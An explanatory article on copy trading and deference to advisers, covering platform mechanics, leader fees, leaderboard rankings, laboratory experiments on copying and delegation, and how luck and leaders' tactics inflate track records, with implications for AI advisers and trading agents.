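# Copy trading and deference to AI advisers

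## What are copy trading and deference to an adviser?

In copy trading, an investor links an account to another trader's account, and software automatically repeats that trader's purchases and sales. A leader is a trader whose trades others can copy, and a copier is someone whose money mirrors those trades. A follower is anyone who subscribes to a trader's activity, with or without copying the trades. Platforms such as eToro and ZuluTrade began offering the service in the late 2000s, and large cryptocurrency exchanges, including Binance and Bybit, added it in the early 2020s. ZuluTrade advertises over 30 million accounts and over 2 million leaders, according to *Copy Trading and the Rise of the Shadow Intermediary* (Guan, 2026).

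*Online Imitative Trading Practices* (2025), a report by IOSCO, the international association of securities regulators, distinguishes copy trading from mirror trading, which is more automated and gives the copier less choice over what to copy. It also describes social trading, in which people share their trades and ideas online and each person decides whether to act on them. Most of the regulators IOSCO surveyed use the terms interchangeably.

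### How a copy trade works

*Stranger Danger?* (Kawai, Soska and colleagues, 2024) describes how copy trading worked on TraderWagon, a platform that placed its users' trades on Binance's derivatives market. Suppose a leader with $100 in a trading account puts a tenth of it, $10, into a cryptocurrency. If a copier with $10,000 has chosen the fixed-ratio mode, which reproduces the leader's proportions, the software buys $1,000 of the same cryptocurrency for the copier. If the leader then puts $20 into another asset, the software buys $2,000 of that for the copier. The copier does not confirm either purchase, and when the leader sells, the copier's account sells as well.

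In the other mode, which uses fixed amounts, the copier might assign $500 to the leader and $100 to each position. The copier then gets $100 of each asset, although the leader put twice as much into the second. The copier therefore follows the leader's choice of assets but not the leader's judgment about how much to bet on each. In both modes, the copier decides when to start and stop copying.

The leader never holds the copier's money. TraderWagon kept the digital keys that let it place orders in each user's exchange account, and whenever a leader traded, it sent a matching order for every copier. eToro warns its users that they may have no control over timing or price, so their results can differ from the leader's. IOSCO points out that when a leader has many copiers, their buying at once may push the price up, so that some of them pay more than the leader did.

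### Who earns what

Under a profit share, the leader receives a percentage of copiers' gains and bears none of their losses. On TraderWagon, the leader's share was 10%. If the copier's $1,000 position gained 20%, or $200, the leader received $20 and the copier kept $180 before trading fees. The leader's own $10 position earned $2. If the price fell 20% instead, the copier lost $200 and the leader lost $2. In any week that the copier finished in profit, the leader also received 10% of the fees the copier had paid for copying.

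The platform earns commissions on trades whether they make or lose money. Kawai and colleagues see this as a conflict of interest, since the platform may put trading volume ahead of its users' results.

Other platforms pay leaders on a different basis. Guan compared nine of them, and five show the range:

| Platform | What the leader earns | What the copier pays |
|---|---|---|
| Bybit | 10% to 15% of each copier's net profit | The profit share and transaction fees |
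| PrimeXBT | A 20% profit share | The leader's 20% and another 20% to the platform |
| eToro (outside the US) | 1.5% a year of the money copying the leader | Price spreads and transaction fees |
| ZuluTrade | About $5 per $100,000 traded | No user fee, according to its advertising |
| Collective2 | A flat fee of $25 to $300 a month | The leader's fee and a platform subscription |

An eToro leader therefore earns more by attracting more money, and a ZuluTrade leader earns more by generating more trades, even if the copiers' returns stay the same.

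Platforms ask little of people who want to become leaders. ZuluTrade tells applicants that anyone can become one, and many of its leaders appear only under a username. eToro asks for at least two months of trading history on the platform, a full name, a picture and a minimum investment. The American apps dub and Autopilot also let users copy people who never applied to be leaders, by offering portfolios that track the publicly disclosed trades of politicians and fund managers, often with a delay.

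### Reading a track record

Copiers usually find leaders through a leaderboard, a list that the platform ranks by a default measure of its choice. TraderWagon's front page originally ranked portfolios by their return over 30 days. Bybit sorted its list by the combined profit of a leader's copiers over seven days. Binance lets users compare several measures over 7, 30 or 90 days, but it still has to choose the order in which names first appear. Kawai and colleagues found that copiers largely follow the default order.

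The two most common measures can rank the same traders in opposite order. Return on investment (ROI) is profit or loss as a percentage of the money put in. Profit and loss (PnL) is the amount made or lost in currency. A trader who turns $100 into $150 has an ROI of 50% and a PnL of $50. Another who turns $100,000 into $102,000 has an ROI of 2% and a PnL of $2,000. The first trader therefore ranks higher by ROI but lower by PnL.

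Neither figure measures how much risk the trader took. A high ROI can come from one small price movement and a lot of leverage, which is trading with borrowed funds. Leverage multiplies both gains and losses. At tenfold leverage, $100 of a trader's own money controls a $1,000 position, so a 5% price rise earns $50, half of the original $100, and a 10% fall loses the full $100.

Drawdown, the fall of an account from its highest value to a later low, can show losses that ROI does not. An account that grows from $1,000 to $2,000 and then drops to $1,200 has an ROI of 20% since it opened but a drawdown of 40%, which is roughly what a copier who joined at the peak has lost.

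A leader's performance record also may not cover all of their trading. TraderWagon calculated performance separately for each portfolio and let a leader publish up to six, so a leader could show one portfolio with a 12% gain after closing another with a 92% loss.

### Deference and reliance

Deference is adopting an adviser's choice in place of one's own judgment. Copiers do this in an extreme form, because they need not form any view of the individual trade. Researchers who study advice usually work with something milder. In the judge-advisor set-up, a person (the "judge") receives advice and must decide what to do with it; in many experiments the person answers once before seeing the advice and again afterwards. *Measuring and mitigating overreliance to build human-compatible AI* (2025) describes two common measures of how far the advice moved the person. The switch fraction is how often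 people drop their first answer for the adviser's. The weight of advice applies to numerical estimates:

weight of advice = (final estimate − first estimate) ÷ (advice − first estimate)

Someone who first guesses 100, hears an adviser's guess of 200 and settles on 150 has given the advice a weight of 0.5. The weight does not measure whether moving was a good idea.

For that, one has to know who was right. *Biased Minds Meet Biased AI* (2025) sorts the cases in which a person's first answer and an AI system's advice differ. With one of the two correct, there are four possible results:

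| | Person keeps the first answer | Person adopts the advice |
|---|---|---|
| First answer right, advice wrong | Correct self-reliance | Overreliance |
| First answer wrong, advice right | Underreliance | Correct reliance on the AI |

If the first answer and the advice agree, the final answer gives no evidence of reliance in either direction.

Appropriate reliance means following advice when it is right and rejecting it when it is wrong. The two possible errors should be counted separately. *AI, Take the Wheel* (2026), a study of teams answering questions with AI help, found that teams missed 3.9% of their opportunities to adopt correct advice (underreliance), while wrong advice misled them in 1.7% of the cases where they had started out right. Underreliance rose to 64.5% when one AI system had confirmed a team's wrong answer, so much of what looks like stubbornness in those cases is deference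 to a different adviser.

Researchers disagree about how demanding the standard should be. *From Trust to Appropriate Reliance* (2026) requires people to tell good advice from bad. On this view, a user who accepts everything from a highly accurate system may score well but is merely complying. *Appropriate Reliance on AI Advice* (2023) supports the requirement on practical grounds, because people who accept all advice add nothing of their own and so perform only as well as the adviser.

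*A Decision Theoretic Framework for Measuring AI Reliance* (2024) objects that the usual definition lacks a formal statistical basis. It defines reliance as the probability that a person follows the recommendation, and treats the difficulty of telling good recommendations from bad ones separately. To see why this separation is useful, suppose an adviser is right nine times in ten, the user alone is right six times in ten, and the user cannot spot the adviser's mistakes. The user's best policy is then to always follow the adviser. Some of the adviser's errors will still replace a correct first answer. The table above accurately counts these cases as overreliance, but it would be odd to blame the user for them, since no better policy was available.

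Overreliance, in the sense that matters for design and regulation, therefore means following wrong advice when the person's own judgment, or a check within reach, would have done better. *Monitoring Human Dependence On AI Systems With Reliance Drills* (2024) uses a similar benchmark, comparing the advice with the answer the person would have reached alone. By that benchmark, a doctor who rejects an accurate AI diagnosis is underreliant, and the patient may be harmed. More deference can make decisions better or worse, so *AI Reliance and Decision Quality* criticizes research that treats reliance and decision quality as the same thing.

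### Advice, rankings and standing authority

How much power an adviser has depends a good deal on what happens when the person does nothing. Advice that the person may reject has no effect until they act on it, whereas under standing authority the adviser's decisions take effect until the person steps in. A ranking has its effect earlier, while the person is still looking at the options. It leaves the choice open but determines what people see first, and Kawai and colleagues review research on search engines that has found that the top results get most of the clicks.

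IOSCO reports that European Union rules treat automatic execution of a leader's trades as portfolio management, while a service that needs the client to act before each trade may count as investment advice or the passing on of orders. Platforms in Israel let users either have every trade copied automatically or receive a notification and decide for themselves. Oxford Faculty of Law Blogs (2025) draws the same distinction between copy trading, which makes the trade for the user, and a stock tip on TikTok, where viewers still have to buy the stock themselves.

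Copy trading combines a ranking with standing authority. The leaderboard influences which leader a person picks, and the platform then carries out that leader's decisions automatically. Recommendation feeds on video and shopping sites are rankings. AI advisers are AI systems that recommend a choice or carry it out with permission. Among them, chat assistants mostly give advice that the user can ignore, although an assistant with access to someone's email or bank account may also hold standing authority. Robo-advisers have standing authority within a fairly narrow mandate. They typically assign clients to a portfolio based on a questionnaire and then rebalance it by formula.

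Trading agents can act on a customer's authority or only advise. *Robinhood just rolled out trading agents to millions* (Roberts, 2026) reports that the American brokerage's agents, released in September 2026, can run a strategy overnight on standing instructions, but users can also require approval before each trade. Requiring approval formally makes the agent an adviser again, though a customer who approves every request without reading it is no longer using that veto. Trading agents can also be hard to distinguish from copy trading, since some regulators told IOSCO that brokers already offer AI-based algorithms as leaders for customers to copy.

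### Copy trading as evidence

Copy trading is informative about deference because people do it with their own money and leave a record. On TraderWagon the average copier entrusted $1,000 to $2,000 to a leader, far more than is normally at stake in an experiment on advice. Kawai and colleagues collected the displayed results, the number of copiers and the leaders' positions from the platform's public data feed, eventually recording portfolios as often as every ten minutes. Tong and Preda write in *Trading on Social Trading Platforms* that some platforms have also given researchers the traders' messages and networks of contacts, and they cite one eToro dataset with over 3 million investors and more than 40 million trades. Researchers can often see a leader's record, how many people copied the leader and how much money the copiers later made or lost. The same sequence is much harder to assemble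 for conversations with a chat assistant.

The copy trading record cannot by itself show how people treat AI advisers. Leaders are human, and they may trade differently once others are watching. Markets are also noisy, so a bad decision can make money and a careful one can lose it. If 1,000 leaders guessed the direction of the market each week, with even odds, about 31 of them would be right five weeks in a row, and their profiles could make them look skilled. The data also don't include the trades that copiers would have made on their own, which are needed to judge whether any particular copier was overreliant.

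## Why do people copy others, and how does it change the risk they take?

In a laboratory, researchers decide who sees other people's results and who can copy them, so they can observe what similar people do without a leaderboard. Platform data lack this comparison. *Copy Trading* (Apesteguia, Oechssler and Weidenholzer, 2018) reports the first controlled experiment on the practice, with 176 participants from a student pool in Heidelberg.

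### Four assets and three groups

Participants first picked one of four coin-toss lotteries, and their choice measured their taste for risk. The safest lottery paid €8 or €7.20, and the riskiest paid €20.80 or €0.80. Three of the 176 participants picked the riskiest, which only someone who enjoys risk should want because it paid slightly less on average than the second riskiest.

They then chose one of four assets, each with a starting price of 100, and decided in each of 40 periods whether to sell or hold. Two of the assets could crash, which would fix their price at 50 permanently. Participants knew all the odds and could simulate price paths as often as they liked. The last two columns below follow from those odds.

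| Asset | Price movement in each period | Chance of a crash within 40 periods | Average value if held to the end |
|---|---|---|---|
| A | None | None | 100 |
| B | Up 5% or down 4% | None | 122 |
| C | Up 5.5% or down 3%, with a 1% crash risk | 33% | 127 |
| D | Up 10% or down 3%, with a 4% crash risk | 80% | 118 |

Everyone invested twice, and only the second round differed between groups. One group of 80 repeated the task. A second group of 48 first saw a list of those 80 people's first-round choices and earnings, ranked from highest to lowest. A third group of 48 saw the same list with a copy button beside each entry. Pressing it gave the copier whatever that person earned in the second round, though the copier could not see that person's second-round choice.

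When luck plays a large part, a ranking by earnings favors people who took big risks. If 100 people hold asset D to the end, about 80 finish with 50 and the other 20 average almost 400. Those 20 appear at the top of the list, many screens above the people who made the same choice and lost.

### What the list and the button changed

Of the 48 people with a copy button, 17 (35%) used it. Twelve of them copied the top earner, and 15 copied someone who had held asset D. Only five of the 17 had chosen D themselves in the first round.

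| Group | Chose D in round one | Chose D in round two |
|---|---|---|
| No information | 12 of 80 (15%) | 26 of 80 (32.5%) |
| Ranked list | 11 of 48 (23%) | 23 of 48 (48%) |
| Ranked list and copy button | 15 of 48 (31%) | 31 of 48 (65%) |

The 65% includes the copiers, whom Apesteguia and colleagues classified by the asset their leader had held in round one. Comparing it with the 32.5% overstates the effect, because the groups already differed before anyone saw a list. The share of people holding D rose by 17.5 percentage points without information, 25 with the list, and 33 with the list and the button. The button's separate effect is the least certain. Eight more people ended up with D in the copy-button group than in the list group, but four more had started with it.

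The evidence for an effect of the list itself is stronger. The share of people choosing C or D, the two assets that could crash, rose from 50% to 60% without information and from 46% to 83% with the list. People who had seen the list also held D for about 21 periods on average and sold at about 201, compared with 11 periods and 146 in the group without it. In the copy-button group, 16 of the 31 people who didn't copy anyone chose D. Much of the extra risk therefore came from people who looked at the list and then traded for themselves, and that part would probably remain if the button were removed.

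The list showed five names per screen. In the copy-button group, 29% of people never went past the top five, compared with 4% of those who had only the list. People who stopped there never saw how badly D could turn out, and they were somewhat more likely to copy. It's hard to say which caused which, because someone who has already decided to copy the top earner has little reason to read on.

More cautious people copied more. Those who chose a lottery one step safer were about 33 percentage points more likely to copy. This estimate is rough because only 17 people copied, and its statistical significance is borderline after controlling for other characteristics. Gender, the ability to calculate an expected value and a self-described tendency to follow others did not predict copying.

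Investors who see other people's results sometimes take less risk. Apesteguia and colleagues discuss an earlier laboratory market in which traders who could observe others held safer portfolios. The researchers suspect that the display drew attention to the benefits of caution by including what portfolios would have earned had events gone differently. They expect real platforms to increase risk-taking more than their own experiment did, because users join to copy others and can easily mistake a leader's luck for skill. Field data on rankings can test part of that prediction.

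### Judging a choice before the outcome is known

The participants with the copy button earned the most on average, mostly because the top earner, whom 12 people had copied, switched from D to the much safer asset B in the second round and did well with it. The copiers had picked someone who had gambled successfully, but they ended up with a fairly cautious investment. Their earnings depended on one person's change of mind and one run of prices, so the result is poor evidence about copying in general.

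Apesteguia and colleagues judge welfare *ex ante*, meaning that a choice is good if it suits the person's own tastes, given what they knew when they made it. Someone who bets the rent on a coin toss has made a bad choice even if they win. Based on the lottery choices, one person in the copy-button group should have wanted asset D, but 31 chose it or copied someone who had.

The principle is sound, but applying it requires knowing how much risk each person wanted, and the experiment gives conflicting evidence on that. In the first round, before anyone had seen a list, 41% of participants chose a riskier asset than their lottery choice implied. D's share then doubled in the group that received no information. Either people made mistakes even without copying, or the lottery is an unreliable guide to how much risk they want in an investment. Apesteguia and colleagues concede that it is hard to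 say which choice is the right benchmark.

Their prediction also assumes that investors hold D to the end, and almost nobody did. After ten periods, D is worth about 111 on average and C about 107, so D is a less obvious mistake for someone who plans to sell early. It is still an odd choice for a cautious person, since D has a 34% chance of crashing in those ten periods, compared with 10% for C.

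Taking more risk can also make an investor better off. Lund University's *Why someone else should make your financial decisions* describes an experiment in which people showed less loss aversion when deciding for others. Loss aversion makes people turn down profitable investments, so a delegate who takes more risk may raise their expected returns. By that reasoning, a timid investor who moves from A to C because of the list may well be better off. The move to D is harder to defend, because an investor who holds D to the end takes more risk than with C for a lower average return.

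Comparing the groups provides a better argument. Everyone already knew the odds, so the list added no information about them, yet seeing it changed what people chose. Unless it also changed their tastes within a few minutes, people in at least one of the groups were choosing against their own preferences. The lottery results suggest that the people who saw the list were doing so, but don't prove it.

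The experiment is thus better evidence of increased risk-taking than of harm. In the abstract of their 2018 working paper, Apesteguia, Oechssler and Weidenholzer concluded that copy trading "reduces ex-ante welfare". They left this out of the abstract when they published *Copy Trading* in *Management Science* (2020), but kept the conclusion that it leads to excessive risk-taking. New data do not seem to explain the change. Their *Online Appendix to "Copy trading"* (2019) lists the asset choices of the 159 people who copied nobody, and the shares who chose D in the second round match those in the working paper.

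### Four motives for delegating

The Heidelberg experiment shows whom people copied but not why they wanted to copy at all. In *Motives for Delegating Financial Decisions*, Freer, Friedman and Weidenholzer (2026) tried to separate four possible reasons: shifting blame, avoiding the effort of deciding, chasing past performance, and making risk more acceptable. They tested 589 people in the UK online and ran a follow-up with another 200 in 2025.

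Investors completed tasks at three levels of difficulty. They could hand over the last task at each level to one of five earlier participants for a fee of 10 pence or £1. Investors who did so received that person's choice, and a new coin toss decided what it paid.

In the trivial task, investors chose between winning 100 tokens on heads and winning 100 tokens on tails, so the choice didn't affect their chances. In the simple task, they chose from six gambles, two of which were worse than another on the list regardless of the investor's taste for risk. In the complex task, they divided 100 units among six such gambles.

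The researchers chose the five earlier participants so that those with better judgment had earned less. Three had a high quality rating, meaning that their choices wasted little money, and had earned between £2.50 and £3.50. The other two had a low rating but had earned £4.60 and £8.50, mostly through luck. Some investors saw both the ratings and the earnings, and others saw only one.

| Motive | What it predicts | What investors did |
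|---|---|---|
| Shifting blame | People delegate even when the choice makes no difference | 44% to 55% delegated the trivial task, depending on the fee and the information shown |
| Saving the cost of deciding | People delegate more as tasks get harder | Delegation was 11 points higher for the complex task than for the trivial one, but only 1 point higher for the simple task |
| Chasing past performance | People pick the highest earners | Over 90% of delegations went to the two top earners when ratings were hidden, and about half when both were shown |
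| Making risk more acceptable | People delegate more once the options differ in risk, and pick someone bolder than themselves | Neither happened |

The most surprising result came from the trivial task, where 44% of investors agreed to pay £1 for someone else to choose between heads and tails, even with the earnings hidden. Carelessness does not seem to explain this, since the third of investors who answered every comprehension question correctly on the first try behaved much like the rest.

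It is less clear whether people delegate to avoid blame. Freer and colleagues use "blame shifting" for every kind of reluctance to decide, including the wish to avoid regret, and they infer this motive by ruling out others. If people delegated because of a steady dislike of responsibility, the same people should do it repeatedly. But those who delegated the trivial task were only slightly more likely to delegate the simple one than those who hadn't (54% compared with 49%). Delegation was also 9 percentage points more common in the first block of tasks than in the last, which suggests that some people were just trying out the option.

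The questionnaire evidence is mixed too. In an earlier version of the paper, Freer, Friedman and Weidenholzer (2023) found no link between personality and delegation. The 2026 version reports a link for an item labeled "blameshifting", but the link disappears among investors who made no mistakes on the comprehension questions.

The follow-up experiment tested whether people delegate to avoid work. Investors had to complete each task before they could hand it over, so delegating saved them no effort. The delegation rate fell by only about 7 percentage points, a borderline result. Many people who delegated the complex task may therefore have done so more because they doubted their own answer than because they wanted to avoid the effort.

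If investors delegated for reassurance, they paid too much for it. In the groups charged a £1 fee, between 57% and 66% delegated the complex task, even though poor choices on it cost the median investor about 7 pence and nobody more than 39 pence. The 10 pence fee in the low-fee groups was easier to justify on the simple task, where poor choices cost the median investor 25 pence.

Past earnings influenced whom people picked much more than whether they delegated. When investors could see both earnings and ratings, the person who had earned £8.50 was the most popular choice, with about 30% of delegations despite a low rating. When they saw only ratings, over 90% of delegations went to people with good ones. Raising the fee from 10 pence to £1 cut delegation by 17 points when earnings were hidden but had little effect when they were visible. Freer and colleagues suggest this is because £1 looks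 small beside earnings that range from £2.50 to £8.50.

The lack of support for the risk motive helps explain the Heidelberg results. Participants could end up with more risk without wanting it, because they chose to copy whoever had earned the most, and that meant taking on the riskiest asset. This would also explain how the more cautious participants could be the most likely to copy someone with a record of gambling.

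### Which motives could apply to a machine?

Every leader in the two experiments was human, so applying the results to AI advisers requires inference. Doubt about one's own answer is the reason for copying most likely to apply to AI, because it depends on the task being difficult and the adviser seeming competent. The fee discouraged some investors from copying, but asking a chat assistant another question usually costs nothing extra.

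People can chase past performance only if they can see a record of it. A trading algorithm on a leaderboard has such a record, so people could chase its returns as they chase a human leader's. A chat assistant has no public record of how its advice turned out, so its users may rely on their own experience with it instead. A few good answers could then mislead them, as a leader's lucky streak does.

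Blame in the narrow sense needs someone to hold responsible, and software cannot be ashamed or make amends. A user can still blame the company that built it, or tell an employer that the system recommended the decision. Avoiding regret doesn't require anyone to blame, since a person who dreads having made the wrong choice could let a coin decide. Freer and colleagues describe a Swedish experiment in which investors delegated more often to an algorithm than to a human professional, so the lack of a person to blame does not seem to have put them off. Delegation was also associated with a tendency to shift blame, but this was true of delegation in general and doesn't show that anyone wanted an algorithm to blame.

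According to one theory, delegation makes risk more acceptable because losses are easier to bear when a trusted adviser is in charge. People may come to trust an AI adviser in this way, but Freer and colleagues found no sign that people delegate to humans for this reason. An AI adviser could raise its users' risk even if that motive plays no part. If people choose trading agents by recent returns, as the Heidelberg copiers chose leaders, the agents that took the biggest gambles will tend to attract users, including those who would never have taken such gambles themselves.

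## Whom do people copy?

On the platforms researchers have studied, people mostly copy leaders whom the platform ranks highly or whom many others already copy. A leader's rank and number of copiers both depend partly on recent profits, which are a poor guide to future profits. In the Heidelberg experiment, a ranking by earnings drew people toward successful gamblers. Data from real platforms show how strong that attraction is when leaders know about the ranking and can try to climb it.

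### Popularity and the default order

Kawai and colleagues tracked TraderWagon from October 2022 to August 2023 and Bybit from February to August 2023. On both platforms, the number of portfolios on offer grew while the number with any copiers stayed about the same. Bybit consistently had roughly 2,000 portfolios with copiers, and most of the others were dormant.

Both platforms cap the number of people who can copy a portfolio, so the researchers measured popularity as the share of places filled:

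popularity = number of copiers ÷ maximum number of copiers allowed

A TraderWagon portfolio with 50 copiers and 200 places has a popularity of 25%. Bybit's cap on copiers ranges from 100 for a new leader to 2,000 for a leader at the highest level.

They then compared popularity with each portfolio's rank on several measures. Rank 1 is the best, so a correlation near −1 means better-ranked portfolios were more popular, and a correlation near 0 means rank had little relation to popularity.

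| Ranking measure | TraderWagon before its redesign | TraderWagon after its redesign | Bybit |
|---|---|---|---|
| ROI over 30 days | −0.53 (default) | −0.57 | −0.25 |
| Lifetime PnL | −0.20 | −0.06 | −0.57 |
| Share of trades that made money, over 30 days | 0.00 | 0.01 | −0.26 |
| Copiers' combined PnL over 7 days | Not shown to users | Not shown to users | −0.65 (default) |

On each platform, popularity was most closely related to the measure that the platform used by default. TraderWagon's default was 30-day ROI. Bybit's users could see 30-day ROI too, but it was much less closely related to whom they copied. This suggests that the default influenced TraderWagon's copiers, and that they didn't simply consider 30-day ROI the best measure.

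The Bybit figure of −0.65 is weaker evidence than it looks, because Bybit's default measure, copiers' combined profit, depends on popularity. A leader whose 2,000 copiers each make $5 has a total of $10,000 and ranks above a leader whose 50 copiers each make $100, for a total of $5,000. Kawai and colleagues found that the number of copiers was the main influence on a portfolio's rank. Popular leaders would therefore rank highly on Bybit even if nobody looked at the leaderboard. TraderWagon's ROI ranking doesn't have this problem, since a portfolio's ROI is the same however many people copy it.

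### What a place on the first page is worth

High-ranking portfolios on TraderWagon also had high returns, so the researchers needed to separate the effects of ranking and returns on popularity. They took the top 100 portfolios by 30-day ROI, recorded them every twelve hours and estimated how popularity varied with each portfolio's ROI, its age and whether it ranked high enough for the first page.

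They used quantile regression. An ordinary regression estimates the effect on average popularity, which is misleading when most portfolios have few copiers and a handful are full. Quantile regression estimates the effect at a chosen point in the distribution, such as the median or the 90th percentile. Portfolios at the 90th percentile are unusually popular for their characteristics. The table gives the estimated difference in popularity, in percentage points, before and after TraderWagon redesigned its site in March 2023.

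| Characteristic | Median, before | Median, after | 90th percentile, before | 90th percentile, after |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| First-page rank by 30-day ROI | +22.3 | +12.9 | +76.7 | +62.4 |
| First-page rank by long-term PnL | +15.1 | +11.9 | +34.7 | +21.4 |
| 100 percentage points more ROI | +2.9 | +4.8 | +1.8 | +3.6 |
| Previously on the first page by ROI | +6.0 | +4.3 | +58.5 | +51.3 |

Most of these portfolios had 200 places for copiers. At the median, a first-page rank therefore meant about 45 more copiers before the redesign and 26 more after it. An extra 100 percentage points of ROI, enough to double a leader's money, meant at most about 10 more copiers unless it also moved the portfolio onto the first page.

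Portfolios on the first page gained copiers quickly. At the 90th percentile, a first-page rank was associated with a gain of 6 to 7 points in popularity every half day. The last row of the table suggests that some portfolios also kept many of their copiers after dropping off the page.

The estimates probably overstate the effect of appearing on the first page. ROI determines which portfolios appear there, and the regression assumes that each extra point of ROI attracts the same number of copiers. If people care only about exceptional returns, some of that preference will show up as an effect of the page. A cleaner test would compare the portfolio in 18th place, the last on the original page, with the one in 19th, because their returns are nearly the same.

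It is unclear whether copiers relied on TraderWagon's leaderboard any less after the redesign. Before it, the front page listed up to 18 portfolios by 30-day ROI. Afterwards the front page showed only four to eight, chosen by several measures, and a separate leaderboard page listed 20 by seven-day ROI. The estimated effect of a high 30-day rank fell, and Kawai and colleagues conclude that the ranking had lost some of its influence. But they kept using the 30-day ranking to decide which portfolios counted as being on the first page, and only 44% of the top 20 by seven-day ROI were also in the top 20 by 30-day ROI. More than half of the portfolios on the new leaderboard page were therefore counted as being off it, and that error alone could have reduced the estimate.

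Better causal evidence about defaults comes from a Nordic platform where people follow other investors' trades but decide for themselves whether to repeat them. New accounts automatically followed a list of users that the platform had picked, and the list changed over time. Hull and Qi, in *The Impact of Finfluencers on Retail Investment*, used these assignments to estimate how following one of the 100 most-followed users affected a person's portfolio. It raised the overlap between the follower's holdings and the followed user's by 3.8 percentage points, roughly doubling it. Followers picked up index funds this way but not leveraged products.

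The most-followed users on the Nordic platform also tended to have high Sharpe ratios, which measure return relative to volatility. The Sharpe ratio is a more sensible basis for choosing whom to copy than raw ROI, and this pattern suggests ordinary investors can take risk into account. However, the platform rated users by their Sharpe ratios, so these investors may also have been following the ratings they were shown.

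### Why the best record is mostly luck

Monthly trading returns reflect luck far more than skill, so ranking many traders by return picks out the luckiest. Leaderboards therefore don't reliably identify skilled traders, and following the default is not a reasonable way to save time.

Suppose that 1,000 leaders differ in skill, meaning the return each would earn in a month of average luck. Skill averages zero and has a standard deviation of 2%, so about two-thirds of the leaders have a skill between −2% and +2% a month. Luck then adds or subtracts a random amount with a standard deviation of 20%, which is plausible for someone trading cryptocurrency with leverage. If both follow a normal distribution, the best of the 1,000 monthly returns will be about +65%. The skill to expect behind a given return is:

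expected skill = return × skill variance ÷ (skill variance + luck variance)

The variances are the squares of the standard deviations, 4 and 400. For the top leader, the formula gives 65% × 4 ÷ 404, or about 0.6%. Someone who starts copying this leader should expect to gain about 0.6% in the next month and has a 51% chance of making any money. A 10% profit share charged every month would, on average, cost more than the expected gain.

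The most skilled of the 1,000 leaders would have a skill of about 6.5% a month, which is exceptionally high. Yet in a month of average luck, that leader would finish in about 370th place, far below the first page.

Longer records make it easier to tell skill from luck, but the improvement is slow. If the platform ranked the same leaders by their average return over 12 months, the winner would show a return of about 20% a month but have an expected skill of only 2.1% a month. Skill and luck would contribute equally to the ranking only after 100 months, or more than eight years, but half of the portfolios on TraderWagon lasted less than three days.

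Performance chasing means choosing an adviser for recent results that are a poor guide to future ones. The mistake is easy to make because the results are real. The leader did earn 65%, but the profile doesn't show how many others tried something similar and failed.

The example assumes that every leader takes the same amount of risk. When some take more, they take most of the top places on the list, as in the Heidelberg experiment. Suppose that none of the 1,000 leaders has any skill. The monthly returns of 900 cautious leaders have a standard deviation of 10%. The other 100 make bets four times as large, so their returns have a standard deviation of 40%. In a typical month, about 20 of the 100 risky leaders gain more than 34%, while usually none of the cautious ones do. If the first page lists 20 leaders, nearly all of them will therefore be risky ones. Even if the risky leaders lost 5%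 a month on average, they would still take about 19 of the 20 places.

*A normative theory of luck* describes the general result, which comes from a 1991 model by the organization theorist James March. As the number of competitors grows, their average quality matters less to who comes first. The winner is likely to be whoever has the most variable results, even if those results are poor on average. A platform can therefore make its leaderboard less informative by recruiting more leaders.

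### Keeping the winner and closing the rest

A leader can also produce a lucky record on purpose. Kawai and colleagues point out that TraderWagon judged each of a leader's portfolios separately, so a leader could bet on opposite outcomes in several of them, close the losing portfolios and attract copiers to the winning one.

Suppose a leader puts $100 into each of four portfolios and trades at tenfold leverage, so a 5% price movement gains or loses half the money in a portfolio. The price rises 5%, then falls 5%.

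| Portfolio | First bet | Value after the rise | Second bet | Value after the fall |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | Price will rise | $150 | Price will rise | $75 |
| 2 | Price will rise | $150 | Price will fall | $225 |
| 3 | Price will fall | $50 | None, closed | $50 |
| 4 | Price will fall | $50 | None, closed | $50 |

The leader began with $400 and still has $400, minus trading fees. But portfolio 2 now shows an ROI of 125% and two correct calls in a row. One of the four portfolios would have had that record whichever way the price moved, provided it moved by 5% each time. Since ROI is a percentage, the leader could produce the same record with $4 if the platform allowed trades that small.

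Kawai and colleagues found that after a portfolio reached the first page, between half and three-quarters of the leader's profit came from a share of copiers' profits. This figure is an average of ratios comparing leaders' earnings from their own positions with their total earnings. Leaders who earned almost nothing from their own positions push it up, so the typical share may be lower. Those leaders also benefit most from a high ROI on a tiny stake.

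It isn't known how many leaders make opposite bets. The study describes the strategy but doesn't count how often leaders used it. It traces one leader who opened dozens of portfolios over several months. The fourth reached TraderWagon's front page in February 2023, and most of the later ones closed at a loss within a few days. This leader may have been trying out ideas and dropping the failures, but the effect on the leaderboard is the same, because copiers saw the success on the front page and the failures disappeared.

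Bybit's ranking by copiers' combined profit is harder to manipulate cheaply because it counts dollars, not percentages. But leaders could still raise their copiers' combined profit by copying their own portfolios, since a leader could also be a copier and, from April 2023, could open additional accounts that users could not easily connect to them. Bybit forbids leaders from holding several portfolios to hedge, though Kawai and colleagues could not tell how strictly it enforces this.

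### After promotion to Gold

Bybit also gives its leaders levels, from Cadet up to Gold, which they reach by depositing money and making consistent profits. A Gold label looks like a more careful judgment than a place on a seven-day leaderboard. Gold leaders can take on up to 2,000 copiers and keep 15% of the copiers' profits.

Newly promoted Gold portfolios started near the top of the leaderboard. Some began to fall within two days, and most collapsed about six days later. Their copiers' combined seven-day result was positive for about a week and then turned negative. In the worst quarter of Gold portfolios, copiers were down more than $15,000 within ten days of promotion.

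The timing may have been even worse for new copiers than this suggests. A seven-day figure recorded on the day of promotion covers only the week before it. The figure turned negative about a week later, when those earlier profits had dropped out of it. Much of the apparent week of gains could therefore have gone to people who were already copying, while those attracted by the Gold label were exposed mainly to the losses.

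The $15,000 is a total for all of a portfolio's copiers and may include losses on positions that were still open. Copiers had typically entrusted about $500 to a leader. The average loss would be $7.50 per copier if all 2,000 places were full, or $150 with 100 copiers. Either way, the label did not identify leaders who were about to do well. Some decline was likely even if the leaders traded exactly as before, because Bybit promotes people after a good run, and such runs tend not to last.

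Gold and other higher-level portfolios were common at both the top and bottom of Bybit's leaderboard, while the middle was almost entirely Cadets. Having many copiers magnifies both a leader's combined profits and combined losses, so a label that attracts many copiers also increases the losses from the leader's next mistake.

### Two readings of the same eToro data

A defender of copying could reply that popularity contains information that a weekly return does not. If thousands of people have looked at a leader and decided to stay, a newcomer might do well to trust their judgment. Two research groups, both of which included the computer scientist Alex Pentland, have tested this idea and reached nearly opposite conclusions. They used the same eToro dataset, which covers June 2011 to November 2013.

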